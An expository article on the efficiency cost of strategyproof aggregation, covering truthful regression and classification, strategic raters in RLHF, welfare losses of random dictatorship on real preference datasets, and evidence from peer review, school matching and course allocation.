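Dekel and colleagues proved that minimizing the sum of absolute errors is truthful if each rater supplies one label and a fixed rule breaks ties. Suppose the fitted line passes below a rater's label. If she reports a different value above the line, her error changes by the same amount for every line near the current one, so the current line is still the best of them. Because the total absolute error is convex, it is also the best overall. She can move the line only by reporting a value below it, which moves the prediction further from her label. In the example, the line stays at 0 whatever the last rater reports.

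That protection increases the squared error from 10, for the least-squares line, to 25, for the line at 0, so the ratio is 2.5. For general features, researchers had known since 2018 only that the best ratio for a deterministic truthful method was between 2 and n. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* proves that this ratio is d + 1.

The method that achieves this ratio still minimizes absolute errors, but it weights each rater's error by the square root of her leverage. A rater's leverage is the fraction of any change in her report that carries over to her own prediction under least squares. The last rater in the example has a leverage of 0.6. Leverage depends only on the public features, so no rater can influence her weight by misreporting. The leverages of all raters add up to d.

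Suppose a retailer forecasts demand as a fixed multiple of shop size. Eleven shops of size 1 each expect to sell 1 unit, and one shop of size 10 expects to sell 20. With equal weights, the small shops narrowly outweigh the large one, so the multiple is 1 and the total squared error is 100, all from the large shop. With the leverage weights, the large shop outweighs the small ones, so the multiple is 2 and the total squared error is 11. The lowest possible total is 9.9, so the leverage weights reduce the approximation ratio from about 10 to 1.11.

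The proof of the general guarantee splits the vector of errors, r, into two perpendicular parts. No choice of coefficients can alter one of them, and its squared length is the least-squares optimum, OPT. Write Pr for the other part, $\tau_i$ for rater i's leverage and $r^*$ for the errors of the least-squares fit. Then

$$\|Pr\|\;\le\;\sum_i\sqrt{\tau_i}\,|r_i|\;\le\;\sum_i\sqrt{\tau_i}\,|r_i^*|\;\le\;\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\tau_i}\;\|r^*\|\;=\;\sqrt{d\cdot\text{OPT}} .$$

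The middle inequality holds because the truthful method minimizes this weighted sum. The two parts together have a squared length of at most OPT + d·OPT. The researchers had proposed weights based on leverage, and ChatGPT derived the guarantee.

The worst case has d + 1 raters, one more than the model can fit exactly, with features that allow a perfect fit only if the labels add up to 0. If the labels add up to t, least squares gives each rater an error of t/(d + 1), for a total squared error of t²/(d + 1). Fitting d of the raters exactly leaves an error of t on the remaining one, so the total squared error is t², which is d + 1 times as large. No deterministic truthful method, or lottery over such methods, can guarantee a ratio below d + 1.

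A lottery that is truthful only in expectation can do far better if raters want to minimize their expected absolute error. To fit one slope and an intercept, it draws one rater, each with probability equal to half her leverage, and picks the least-squares line among those that pass through her reported point. If a rater overstates her label by t, her error rises from zero to t whenever the lottery draws her, which adds half her leverage times t to her expected error. When the lottery draws someone else, her lie may pull the line towards her true label, but this reduces her expected error by at most the same amount. With d coefficients, the lottery fits about d/2 raters exactly and uses the remaining degrees of freedom to fit everyone else.

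| Coefficients, d | Deterministic method | Lottery, raters mind absolute error | Lottery, raters mind squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 | 11 |
| 100 | 101 | 1.98 | 101 |

All these ratios are the best possible in the worst case over features. If raters mind squared error, a lottery guarantees no better ratio than a deterministic method, but for every other power of the error, some lottery guarantees a better one. As on a line, the better lottery works only if the designer knows how much more raters mind a large error than a small one, while the deterministic method works without this knowledge.

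### Several labels per rater

Raters usually label many items, and minimizing absolute error is then no longer truthful, even when the model is a single constant. Suppose three raters each label three items. Two have the labels 1, 1 and 0, and the third has 0, 0 and 0. The median of all nine labels is 0, which gives each of the first two raters a total error of 2. If one of them instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the median becomes 1 and her total error against her true labels falls to 1.

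Dekel and colleagues proposed project-and-fit, which replaces each rater's labels with the constant that fits them best, her median label, and then takes the median of those constants. A rater can change only her own constant, so she has no reason to misreport. In the example, the constants are 1, 1 and 0, so the outcome is 1. Its total error is 5, while the lowest possible total is 4.

The ratio never exceeds 3. Let $e_i(y)$ be rater i's average error when the constant is y, $c_i$ her own best constant, c the method's choice and o the best choice overall. Then

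$$\sum_i e_i(c)\le\sum_i\big(e_i(c_i)+|c_i-c|\big)\le\sum_i\big(e_i(c_i)+|c_i-o|\big)\le\sum_i\big(2e_i(c_i)+e_i(o)\big)\le 3\sum_i e_i(o).$$

The second step works because the median $c$ minimizes the total distance from the constants $c_i$. The ratio approaches 3 when slightly more than half of the raters each label slightly more than half of their examples 1, and every other label is 0. The method then picks 1, although about three quarters of all labels are 0. Dekel and colleagues proved that no deterministic truthful method has a lower ratio.

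### Classification

In classification the labels are yes or no, and a rater's loss is the share of her examples on which the chosen classifier disagrees with her. In *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012) found the best approximation ratios that truthful methods can achieve in two settings, one of which is the choice between accepting everything and rejecting everything.

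With only these two outcomes, a truthful method can use only which outcome each rater's labels favour. If two sets of labels both favoured acceptance but led to different results, a rater whose true labels led to the result she liked less would submit the other set. As a result, no deterministic truthful method can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose one rater prefers acceptance, another prefers rejection, and the method rejects. The first rater may have labelled all of her 101 examples "accept", while the second labelled 51 "reject" and 50 "accept". Rejecting makes 151 errors and accepting makes 51, a ratio of 2.96, and more examples bring it arbitrarily close to 3. If the method accepts instead, the ratio is the same when the second rater labelled all 101 examples "reject" and the first labelled 51 "accept" and 50 "reject".

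A lottery lowers the best ratio to 2. Let x be the share of raters who prefer acceptance. When all raters have equally many examples and accepting is optimal, rejecting makes at most (1 + x)/(1 − x) times as many errors. A lottery that accepts with probability x²/(x² + (1 − x)²) rejects rarely enough to keep the expected ratio at or below 2, and lying can only reduce the chance of a rater's preferred outcome. No truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2 when raters are evenly split, because one outcome must have a probability of at least 1/2, and that outcome may make three times as many errors as the other.

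In the other setting, all raters label the same examples and the method may choose from any family of classifiers. The share of examples on which two labellings differ behaves like a distance, so the argument for random dictatorship with options in an unknown space carries over. Picking one rater at random and choosing the classifier that best fits her labels has a ratio of at most 3 − 2/n with n raters. According to Meir and co-authors, no truthful method can guarantee a lower ratio for every family of classifiers.

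A reward model is also a classifier, because it predicts which of two responses a rater prefers. So if all raters label the same comparisons and care only about how often the reward model agrees with them, a truthful method can keep its errors to about three times the minimum or fewer.

But a low error rate on comparisons doesn't guarantee that a model trained with them will behave well. Suppose 100 raters rank 101 responses. Each has a different favourite, all have the same second choice, and they rank the rest in a common order. A reward model that copies the ranking of a randomly drawn rater agrees with the average rater on about 98% of pairs. However, if the trained model always gives the top-ranked response, the outcome is a random dictatorship, which can provide as little as 1% of the possible welfare in this case.

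### Human feedback on a model's behaviour

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care about the behaviour of the trained model. Each possible response to a prompt has d numerical features, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. Her weights are private and may be negative. She labels s comparisons between responses, and she is more likely to mark the one with the higher reward as better when the difference in reward is larger. The method estimates each rater's weights from her labels and chooses a policy, which assigns a response to each prompt. Welfare is the sum of all raters' expected rewards.

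A strategic rater picks a false vector and answers every comparison as though it were her own. Suppose two raters have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model can give response a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or response b, with features (3/4, 0). The method has unlimited data and maximizes the total estimated reward.

| | Reward of a to rater 1 | Reward of b to rater 1 | Estimated total for a | Estimated total for b | Choice |
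|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 reports (1, 0) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | a |
| Rater 1 reports (1, −1) | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | b |

The first rater raises her true reward from 1/2 to 3/4 by claiming to dislike a feature she does not care about. The second rater's reward falls from 1/2 to 0, and true welfare falls from 1 to 3/4. The lie would be hard to spot in the labels. Under the usual logistic model, an honest rater with the vector (1, 0) would choose b over a in 56% of comparisons, and one who pretends to have (1, −1) would do so in 68%.

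Protecting the worst-off rater doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy that maximizes the lowest reward any rater receives. Suppose the second rater's vector is (1/2, 1/2) instead. Response a gives both raters 1/2, while b gives them 3/4 and 3/8, so the method picks a if both are honest. If the first rater reports (1, −1), her apparent reward from a falls to 0, and the method picks b, which she prefers.

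### The deterministic bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any truthful RLHF method with n raters achieves at most 1/n of the optimal policy's welfare, or 0.1% with 1,000 raters. Their preprint proves this for deterministic methods by showing that any method that beat this bound could be turned into a voting rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out.

1. Each of the m options gets a feature of its own, so a rater's vector simply lists her rewards for the options. The proof translates each ranking into one such vector, with 1 for the first choice, 1 − δ for the second, and values near 0 for the rest, where δ is a very small positive number.
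2. Voters submit rankings, and the voting rule elects the option that the RLHF method picks for the translated vectors. The rule is truthful, because a voter who gained by submitting a false ranking would correspond to a rater who gained by reporting a false vector.
3. If the method's welfare fraction is always above 1/n by some fixed margin, no voter can be a dictator. Suppose voter 1 were one. Let her rank a first and b second, while everyone else ranks b first and a last. The rule elects a, which has a welfare of 1, although b has n − δ.
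4. At least three options can win. When all voters submit the same ranking, the method must pick one of their top two, since every other option has almost no welfare. If only two options could ever win, the voters could all rank two others above them.

A truthful voting rule without a dictator and with at least three possible winners cannot exist, so neither can the better method.

Whether a deterministic method can reach 1/n depends on the scale of the rewards. If every rater's rewards run from 0 to 1, a fixed dictatorship reaches it, because the dictator's favourite has a welfare of at least 1 and no option has more than n. But the RLHF model does not impose a common scale, so another rater's rewards can be any number of times larger than the dictator's. If that rater prefers a different option, the dictatorship's welfare fraction can be arbitrarily close to 0.

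### Does the bound cover lotteries?

The abstract of the published paper by Kleine Buening and colleagues states the n-fold loss for any truthful algorithm, which would include lotteries. The preprint's proof for lotteries uses a compromise option b that every rater ranks second. Rater i ranks her own option $a_i$ first, and her reward is almost 1 for either of these and almost 0 for everything else. The proof treats every truthful lottery as a mixture of dictatorships and rules that let only two fixed options win. Dictatorships never pick b, and with enough options, there is at least one choice of b that the two-option rules pick very rarely. The expected welfare is therefore barely above 1, although picking b would give almost n.

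That description of truthful lotteries is too narrow, because Gibbard's 1977 theorem also allows a coin toss between one rater's top two options. In the preprint's example, a lottery that draws a rater at random and then tosses this coin picks b half the time. With 100 raters, it achieves 50.5% of the possible welfare, although the proof implies a maximum of only slightly more than 1%.

A different example restores the ceiling for rules that use rankings. Move the compromise down to rank r, and give each rater r − 1 options of her own above it, all worth almost 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else. It is again enough to consider lotteries that treat all raters and all options alike. One that draws a rater's ballot picks b with probability at most 1/r, because it cannot favour her r-th choice over a higher one, and one that holds a vote between two random options picks b even less often.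 Every option other than b has a welfare of about 1, so

$$\text{welfare fraction}\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{r}.$$

With 100 raters and r = 2, this is 51%, close to what the top-two draw achieves. It is 2% with r = 100 and 1.01% with r = 10,000. The same ceiling applies to lotteries that also use how strongly the drawn rater feels. If such a lottery gave one option a higher chance than another that she values more, she could gain by swapping the two in her report.

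The preprint's reduction has another gap, which this new example does not close. Gibbard's theorem requires a ranking lottery to be truthful for every set of utilities that fits a voter's ranking, but the translation in step 1 uses only one set per ranking. This makes no difference for deterministic rules, because a voter's ranking alone determines which of two options she prefers. But her preference between two lotteries may also depend on how much she values the middle option.

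For example, suppose a method uses one rater's reward vector to give her whichever is better for her, option a or a coin toss between b and c. This method is truthful. The voting rule built from it translates each ranking into a reward vector that puts the second choice almost level with the first, so the rule picks a unless the voter ranks a last, in which case it tosses the coin. A voter who values b at 1, a at 0.1 and c at 0 gets a, worth 0.1, if she ranks honestly, but she gets the coin toss, worth 0.5, if she ranks a last. The voting rule is therefore not truthful in Gibbard's sense, although the method behind it is truthful, so his theorem cannot be applied to the rule.

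Gibbard later proved a similar theorem for rules that use intensities, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen explain that it covers only indirect mechanisms with a finite number of possible reports. A rater who reports a vector of real numbers has infinitely many possible reports. The theorem might apply if each rater directly chose her answers to a fixed list of $s$ comparisons, since there are only $2^s$ ways to answer. But in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, she chooses a vector and her answers then vary at random.

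### A simpler argument for the same bound

The n-fold bound does hold for every truthful lottery in the RLHF model, because the model lets some raters care far more than others. In an example with n raters and n options, each option has its own feature, and rater i receives a reward of $w_i$ from option i and nothing from any other. Her expected reward is therefore $w_i$ times the probability that option i wins.

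The probability that a supporter's option wins cannot depend on the $w_i$ she reports, or she would always report whichever positive number made that probability highest. Suppose every $w_i$ equals a tiny number ε. At least one option wins with probability 1/n or less, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. If that option's value to its supporter rises from ε to 1, its probability of winning does not change. The expected welfare is then at most 1/n + ε, while the best possible is 1.

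This argument applies whether or not the lottery uses preference intensities, and it does not need Gibbard's theorem. It also gives the exact limit for lotteries when rewards cannot be negative. Random dictatorship picks each rater with probability 1/n and chooses her favorite option, which gives her at least as much as the best option overall would. Its expected welfare is therefore at least 1/n of the optimum.

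A truthful method loses value because it must ignore any rater's claim to care more than others. Lee's example of one rater with enormous stakes showed the same obstacle for rankings, and here even direct reports of intensity do not help. If the designer rescales all rewards to run from 0 to 1, every rater has the same maximum stake and this argument no longer works. For rankings, and for lotteries that use one random rater's intensities, the example with the compromise at rank r still brings the ceiling towards 1/n. For lotteries that combine everybody's intensities on the rescaled rewards, the general proof so far only rules out ratios above 0.94.

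### Why the bound needs many options

The limit can be 1/n only if there are at least as many options as raters. When rewards cannot be negative, picking one of m options uniformly at random is truthful and achieves at least 1/m of the best option's welfare. If m is below n, the argument with unequal stakes still works with m raters who each value a different option and others who value none. The exact limit for truthful lotteries without a common scale is therefore the larger of 1/m and 1/n. A developer who asks 1,000 raters to choose among five versions of a model can guarantee 20% of the possible welfare, compared with the 0.1% that 1/n would give.

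When rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the bound requires even more options. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's lottery guarantees an approximation ratio of at least $0.37\,m^{-3/4}$ with m options, whatever the number of raters. With 1,000 raters, this exceeds 1/1,000 as long as there are fewer than about 2,650 options. The example with a compromise at rank r uses n(r − 1) + 1 options, because each of the n raters ranks a different set of options above the compromise, with no overlap. It needs 999,001 options to limit ranking lotteries to 0.2% with 1,000 raters. With only two options and rescaled rewards, a majority vote is truthful and optimal.

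Even the deterministic proof fails with three options if it uses only the translated vectors. A designer could exclude one option and hold a majority vote between the other two, x and y. If x wins, at least half of the voters prefer it to y, so each of those voters ranks x in their top two and values it at almost 1. The rule therefore achieves about half of the optimum on every set of translated vectors. The proof works with three options if it can use other vectors, because the excluded option could then be the only one that anybody values.

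A language model can give an astronomical number of responses, but that alone does not match the proofs' assumptions. The proofs also give every option its own feature, so that raters can value it independently of the others. If responses differ in a single feature, such as length, and rewards are linear, each rater wants either the longest response or the shortest. Only those two options then matter, however many responses the model can produce. For 1,000 raters, the argument with unequal stakes uses 1,000 features, and each rater values a different one.

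## How much welfare is lost on real human preferences?

The worst cases for human feedback depend on unusual combinations of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the welfare loss on preferences that real people expressed about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. Random dictatorship, the only truthful rule they tested, lost 16% to 42% of the possible welfare.

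### Describing a system by its impact

In their model, an AI system answers a stream of queries, each a choice between two options. As in the model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a rater's utility from an option is a weighted sum of its features. For a query $z$, let $\alpha_z$ be the first option's features minus the second's, $p_z$ the probability that the system picks the first option, and $\theta_i$ rater i's weights. A coin toss would pick the first option half the time, so the system improves on it for rater i by $(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i$. Her welfare is the average over all queries:

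$$U_i=\mathbb E_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\cdot\theta_i\big]=\theta_i\cdot\psi,\qquad \psi=\mathbb E_z\big[(p_z-\tfrac12)\,\alpha_z\big].$$

The system's impact, $\psi$, is a vector listing how much more of each feature the system delivers, on average, than coin tosses would. Welfare is linear in the impact, because each rater multiplies the amounts delivered by her own weights and adds them up, but it depends on a model's internal parameters in a more complicated way.

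Suppose a food charity has to choose between two recipients in each query. The first is always 2 units needier. In half of the queries the two are equally close, and in the other half the second is 2 units closer. Three raters give need and closeness the weights (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 1). If a system always picks the needier recipient, its recipients are on average 1 unit needier and half a unit less close than if it tossed a coin, so its impact is (1, −1/2). The raters' weights add up to (6, 4), so total welfare is 6 × 1 − 4 × 1/2 = 4, the highest possible.

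### Voting on each query

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is truthful if it settles each query by a separate vote in which extra support for an option never makes that option less likely to be chosen. The rule uses a rater's reported weights only to work out which option she prefers on each query. Her welfare is a sum over queries, and her vote on each one can only help the option she votes for. Honest weights therefore give her the best vote on every query, and she gains nothing by exaggerating them.

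A designer can choose a different voting rule for each query, such as a simple majority, a two-thirds majority with a default, or a vote that gives doctors more weight on medical questions. Random dictatorship, which draws one rater and answers every query her way, also belongs to this family. It has the same expected impact as drawing a new rater for each query, where each option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes.

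In the charity example, all three raters prefer the needier recipient when both are equally close. When need and closeness conflict, the rater with weights (1, 2) prefers the closer recipient and the other two prefer the needier one. A majority vote therefore achieves the maximum welfare of 4. Random dictatorship picks the closer recipient in a third of those conflicts, which lowers the total to 3.33, or 83% of the maximum.

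A developer can train one model that gives each rater the same welfare as the lottery, instead of training a separate model for every rater and drawing among them. This works even if the model has far fewer parameters than there are queries and cannot match the vote share on every query. The developer fits the vote shares with a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of feature differences into a probability. At the best fit, the prediction errors multiplied by the feature differences average to zero, so the model's impact equals the lottery's.

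For instance, suppose there is a single feature, three quarters of the raters want more of it, and the options differ by 1 unit in half of the queries and by 2 units in the rest. Random dictatorship picks the option with more of the feature 75% of the time. The fitted model picks it 66% of the time when the difference is 1 and 79% when it is 2. On average, both deliver 0.375 more units of the feature per query than coin tosses would. If the raters are unanimous on some queries, as in the charity example, a single model may only approach random dictatorship's impact as its parameters grow.

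### An unbounded worst case

Random dictatorship can still do very badly in this model. Suppose the possible impacts fill a disc of radius 1, as they can when feature differences point in every direction equally often. One rater has the weights (9, 0.1) and nine others each have (−1, 0.1). The weights add up to (0, 1), so the best impact is (0, 1), with a total welfare of 1.

| Rater drawn | Impact | Lone rater's welfare | Welfare of the nine together | Total |
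|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lone rater | (1.00, 0.01) | 9.00 | −8.99 | 0.01 |
| One of the nine | (−1.00, 0.10) | −8.95 | 9.04 | 0.10 |

The lottery's expected total is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.10, or about 0.09, 9% of the optimum. If the second weight is 0.01 for everyone instead of 0.1, the figure falls to 0.9%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every random dictatorship has unbounded distortion, whatever chances the designer gives the raters, provided that the impacts have at least two dimensions and welfare counts more than one rater.

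With ten raters, 9% is already below the 10% (1/n) that random dictatorship guarantees when rewards cannot be negative. That guarantee counts only the drawn rater's own gain, which is valid if no other rater can end up below zero. Here zero is the welfare from coin tosses, and the other raters can lose almost as much as the drawn rater gains. The total can even be negative. If the lone rater's weights are (9.5, 0.1), the best possible total is 1.12, and random dictatorship gets −0.31.

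The lack of a common scale also contributes to the loss. The lone rater cares about nine times as much as each of the others but has only a one in ten chance of being picked. Rescaling all the weight vectors to the same length would raise the fraction of the optimum achieved in the original example from 9% to 80%. But rescaling doesn't help when equally intense groups oppose each other. With five raters at (1, 0.01) and five at (−1, 0.01), random dictatorship achieves 1% of the optimum.

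These ratios are low partly because the optimum is small. In the original example, the raters would gain about 18 in total if each could have her own ideal impact, but their wishes conflict so strongly that no system can achieve a total gain of more than 1. Random dictatorship loses 0.91, which is nearly all of the achievable gain but only 5% of the ideal 18.

Other truthful rules have the same problem, because they too must ignore how strongly raters say they feel. If Ann wants yes and Bob wants no on a single query, the one who cares more may not be the one the rule favours, and total welfare is then no higher than with a coin toss. So without a common scale, no truthful rule can guarantee any positive fraction of the possible gain over coin tosses.

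The welfare loss can be bounded when raters have linear utilities. For this setting, *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) proves bounds on the distortion of voting rules that depend only on the number of features. For random dictatorship among m separate options, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives an upper bound of $m e^{\beta}$ when raters choose with some randomness, where a higher β means more consistent choices. The proof counts only the welfare from cases where the best option wins, which works because the other options cannot contribute negative welfare.

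### Bounding the loss by disagreement

Wojtowicz and colleagues also bound the loss by how far raters' weights lie from the average, $\bar\theta$. If D is the largest distance between any two possible impacts, the loss per rater under equal-chance random dictatorship is at most

$$D\cdot\frac1n\sum_i\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\| .$$

When the lottery draws rater i, it gives her an impact she likes at least as much as the overall optimum. An average rater may like it less, but only to the extent that their weights differ. The loss is therefore at most the distance between their weight vectors times the distance between the two impacts.

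The bound is useful when raters nearly agree, but it can be very loose. In the disc example, the bound is 3.6 per rater, while the actual loss is 0.09. It also counts differences in intensity as disagreement. If all raters' weights point in the same direction but some raters care nine times as much as others, the bound is positive even though every rater has the same ideal impact and random dictatorship loses nothing.

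A more informative measure is the majority margin, which is the gap between the shares of raters who favour each option on a query. An 80–20 split has a margin of 0.6. For a query $z$, let $q_z$ be its frequency, $u_z$ the average rater's utility difference between the two options, and $m_z$ the share of raters who prefer the option with higher average utility minus the share who prefer the other. The definition of impact then gives an exact formula:

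$$\frac{\text{welfare of random dictatorship}}{\text{optimal welfare}}=\frac{\sum_z q_z\,|u_z|\,m_z}{\sum_z q_z\,|u_z|}.$$

The welfare fraction is therefore an average of the margins, with more weight on queries where more is at stake. A margin counts as negative if the majority prefers the option with lower average utility.

### Results on four datasets

The kidney data come from people who each made about 400 choices between two patients described by five features, including years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. The food data come from 19 people connected with the charity 412 Food Rescue, who each made 45 choices between recipient organisations. Moral Machine is a large online experiment in which people choose which group of characters a self-driving car should spare. Wojtowicz and colleagues used data from participants with 100 to 500 responses and removed likely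 bots.

The fourth dataset, Community Alignment, contains more than 200,000 comparisons of language-model responses by over 3,000 people in five countries. Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 people who made at least 20 comparisons. They used a language model to convert each response into a long list of numbers, then reduced the differences between responses to 15 interpretable features.

For each participant, they estimated the feature weights that best explained her choices under the usual logistic model. They then treated the observed queries as the ones the system would face and calculated the exact results of the optimum and of random dictatorship.

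| Dataset | Features | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Average majority margin | Unseen choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15 | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| 412 Food Rescue | 7 | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 20 | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss falls as the majority margin rises. If the stakes were equal on all queries, the share of welfare that random dictatorship retains could be at most the average margin, which is 60% for Community Alignment. It retains 74%, so raters tend to agree more when more is at stake. The other datasets show the same pattern.

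These losses are percentages of the largest possible gain over tossing a coin. A loss of 26% means that random dictatorship picks the option with higher average utility 87% of the time, with queries weighted by their stakes. For Moral Machine, it does so 79% of the time.

Food Rescue has a larger loss than Community Alignment, even though its participants mostly agree on which features are good and differ mainly in how they weight them. As in the charity example, people who all favour needier and closer recipients can still disagree when they have to choose between a needier recipient and a closer one.

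These figures measure the welfare lost under one truthful rule, which may be more than the minimum any truthful rule must lose. Random dictatorship lets a minority of 20% decide a fifth of the time, even when the majority's choice would give higher welfare. A majority vote on each query is also truthful and would lose nothing on such queries. It loses more than random dictatorship only where the majority prefers the option with lower average utility, and there it loses at most twice as much. Its overall loss on Community Alignment is therefore between 0% and 52%. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report the figure, and nobody has a full description of the truthful rules for this setting that would allow a search for the best one.

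When choices are highly predictable, random dictatorship spreads welfare more evenly across raters than either the utilitarian optimum or ordinary RLHF on all four datasets, an advantage that total welfare does not measure. Under all three methods, some Community Alignment raters still end up worse off than they would with coin tosses.

The optimum is also a demanding standard, because reaching it requires people to report honestly how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained with ordinary RLHF has the same impact as random dictatorship if all raters contribute equally to every query and each always marks the option she prefers. Under those conditions, switching from RLHF to random dictatorship loses no welfare. With noisier labels, the two methods differ, and raters can gain by exaggerating.

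### How reliable the estimates are

The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable. On a sample of 200 participants, the fitted weights predicted 60.1% of unseen choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were also badly overconfident, with a log loss (a penalty that is heaviest for confident mistakes) of 1.005, compared with 0.693 for always giving both options a probability of 50%. Errors in the estimated weights probably account for some of the 41.8% loss, because they can make participants seem to disagree more than they do, which lowers the measured margin and raises the measured loss.

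The linear model fits the other datasets better. For kidney allocation, adding squared features raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1%. The room for improvement was small, since participants who saw the same question again changed their answer 6.9% of the time. If the quadratic model is right, a system that maximized welfare under the linear model would lose 1.1% of the possible welfare. On the other datasets this loss was at most 4.0%, and the quadratic model usually predicted choices no better than the linear one. The linear form therefore seems a smaller problem than the choice of features. A feature that matters to raters but is missing from the data affects neither the measured optimum nor the measured loss.

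Strength of preference is also hard to compare between people. The logistic model estimates how strongly someone feels from how predictably she chooses, so a careful participant with mild views may count for more than a careless one with strong views. The estimated optimum depends on this way of scaling preferences, and a different scale could raise or lower the reported losses.

### Evidence from peer review, schools and courses

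Researchers have also measured how much welfare truthful rules lose when people compete for places or prizes. The rules are different in these settings, but the losses are again often well below the worst case.

At scientific conferences, authors often review papers that compete with their own, and can gain by marking them down. *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning* (Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues, 2022) studies a remedy that splits the authors into two groups. Each group reviews the other's papers, and the conference ranks each group's papers separately, so no reviewer can affect her own paper's chances. The drawback is that the best-qualified reviewer for a paper may be in the same group as its author, and so unable to review it.

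A random split can lose almost half of the total match between reviewers' expertise and papers. This happens when each paper has only a few reviewers with any relevant expertise. On data from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference, a random split lost 16.8% on average and a more careful one lost 11.7%. Leaving out the 53 reviewers who had written more than three papers reduced the loss to 8.9%. These losses are smaller than the worst case because real papers usually have several reviewers who are nearly as suitable as the best one.

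Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009) estimated a smaller loss for New York's high schools in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*. The city's matching procedure is close to truthful for students, and it uses a lottery number to break ties between applicants whom a school ranks equally. These tie-breaks can prevent swaps that would help some students and hurt nobody. About 1,500 students, or 1.9% of the sample, could have moved to a school they preferred through such swaps if the city could have collected the same honest rankings without a truthful procedure. The loss in Boston was negligible. Both estimates exclude changes that would help some students a lot while hurting others slightly, so the loss in total welfare could be larger.

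The welfare loss from truthfulness was much larger in course allocation at Harvard Business School, which Budish and Cantillon (2010) studied in *The Multi-unit Assignment Problem*. About 900 students shared some 9,000 places through a draft that gave each student one course per round, in an order that reversed after every round. Students could gain by ranking popular courses too high, since unpopular ones would still be available later. The school had also surveyed students about their true preferences, so Budish and Cantillon could compare these with the preferences students submitted.

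The truthful alternative was random serial dictatorship, which draws a random order and lets each student in turn choose all her courses at once.

| Procedure | Students who get their favourite course | Average rank of a student's ten courses (5.5 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, if everyone were honest | 83% | 7.76 |
| Draft, with students' actual strategic reports | 60% | 8.35 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 47% | 8.94 |

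Manipulation made the draft considerably worse, but the truthful procedure would have been even worse, because a student near the front of the order takes her tenth choice even if it is the favourite of someone near the back, who loses much more than she gains. In the journal version, Budish and Cantillon (2012) again found higher welfare under the manipulated draft than under the truthful procedure, and designed a new draft that reduces the welfare lost to manipulation.

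## What happens if the rule is left open to manipulation?

Even after students manipulated it, Harvard's course draft served them better than the truthful procedure would have. The loss from requiring truthfulness should likewise be measured against the outcome a manipulable rule produces once people respond to it. That outcome depends heavily on who manipulates, since one strategic rater among honest ones can do more damage than a whole group of strategic raters.

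### One strategic rater

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can reduce welfare from almost the maximum to almost zero under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method by Zhong and co-authors. The method estimates each rater's reward weights and picks the policy with the highest total reward, after a cautious allowance for estimation error. The proof assumes unlimited data, so the allowance disappears.

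Suppose there are 101 raters and two possible responses with three features.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

A hundred raters each put a weight of 1 on feature 1 and none on anything else. One other rater puts a weight of 1 on feature 2. Nobody cares about feature 3. If everyone is honest, response a has a total reward of 99.0 and response b has 0.1, so the method picks a, which is worth nothing to the rater who cares about feature 2.

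The method accepts weight vectors of length up to 100. The lone rater can make it pick response b by reporting a weight of 100 on feature 3 and zero on the others, which makes b's total appear to be 99.5 while response a's stays at 99.0. Exaggerating her real interest in feature 2 would not work, because b has so little of it that she would need a weight of about 990. When the method picks b, her own reward rises from 0 to 0.1, and the true total falls from 99.0 to 0.1. If b had even less of feature 2, the true total could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

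In this example, a truthful rule would have lost little or nothing relative to the optimum. Random dictatorship picks response a with probability 100/101 and achieves 99% of the optimum, and a majority vote between the two responses achieves all of it.

The attack relies on a high cap, which lets one rater claim to care as much as the other hundred combined. If the designer rescaled all reports to the same length, that rater could add at most about 1 to response b's total, and response a would win easily. With only two raters, though, the attack works even when their weight vectors have the same length.

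It also relies on the other raters staying honest. If they too raised their weights to 100, response a would have a reported total of about 9,900. With two responses and the same cap for everyone, each rater does best by reporting the longest allowed vector in the direction that favours her preferred response. All raters then have equal influence, and the method becomes a majority vote, which is truthful.

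### When everyone exaggerates on a line

Something similar happens when raters each choose a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend, and the rule takes the plain average of their reports. A rater who finds the average too high gains by lowering her report until the average reaches her ideal or her report reaches 0. The natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports from which no rater can gain by changing only her own.

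Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021) prove in *Proportionality-based Fairness and Strategyproofness in the Facility Location Problem* that every such equilibrium of the average has the same outcome as a truthful rule applied to honest reports. That rule is the median with phantoms spaced evenly from 1/n to (n − 1)/n. They credit Renault and Trannoy (2005) with the same result in a slightly different setting.

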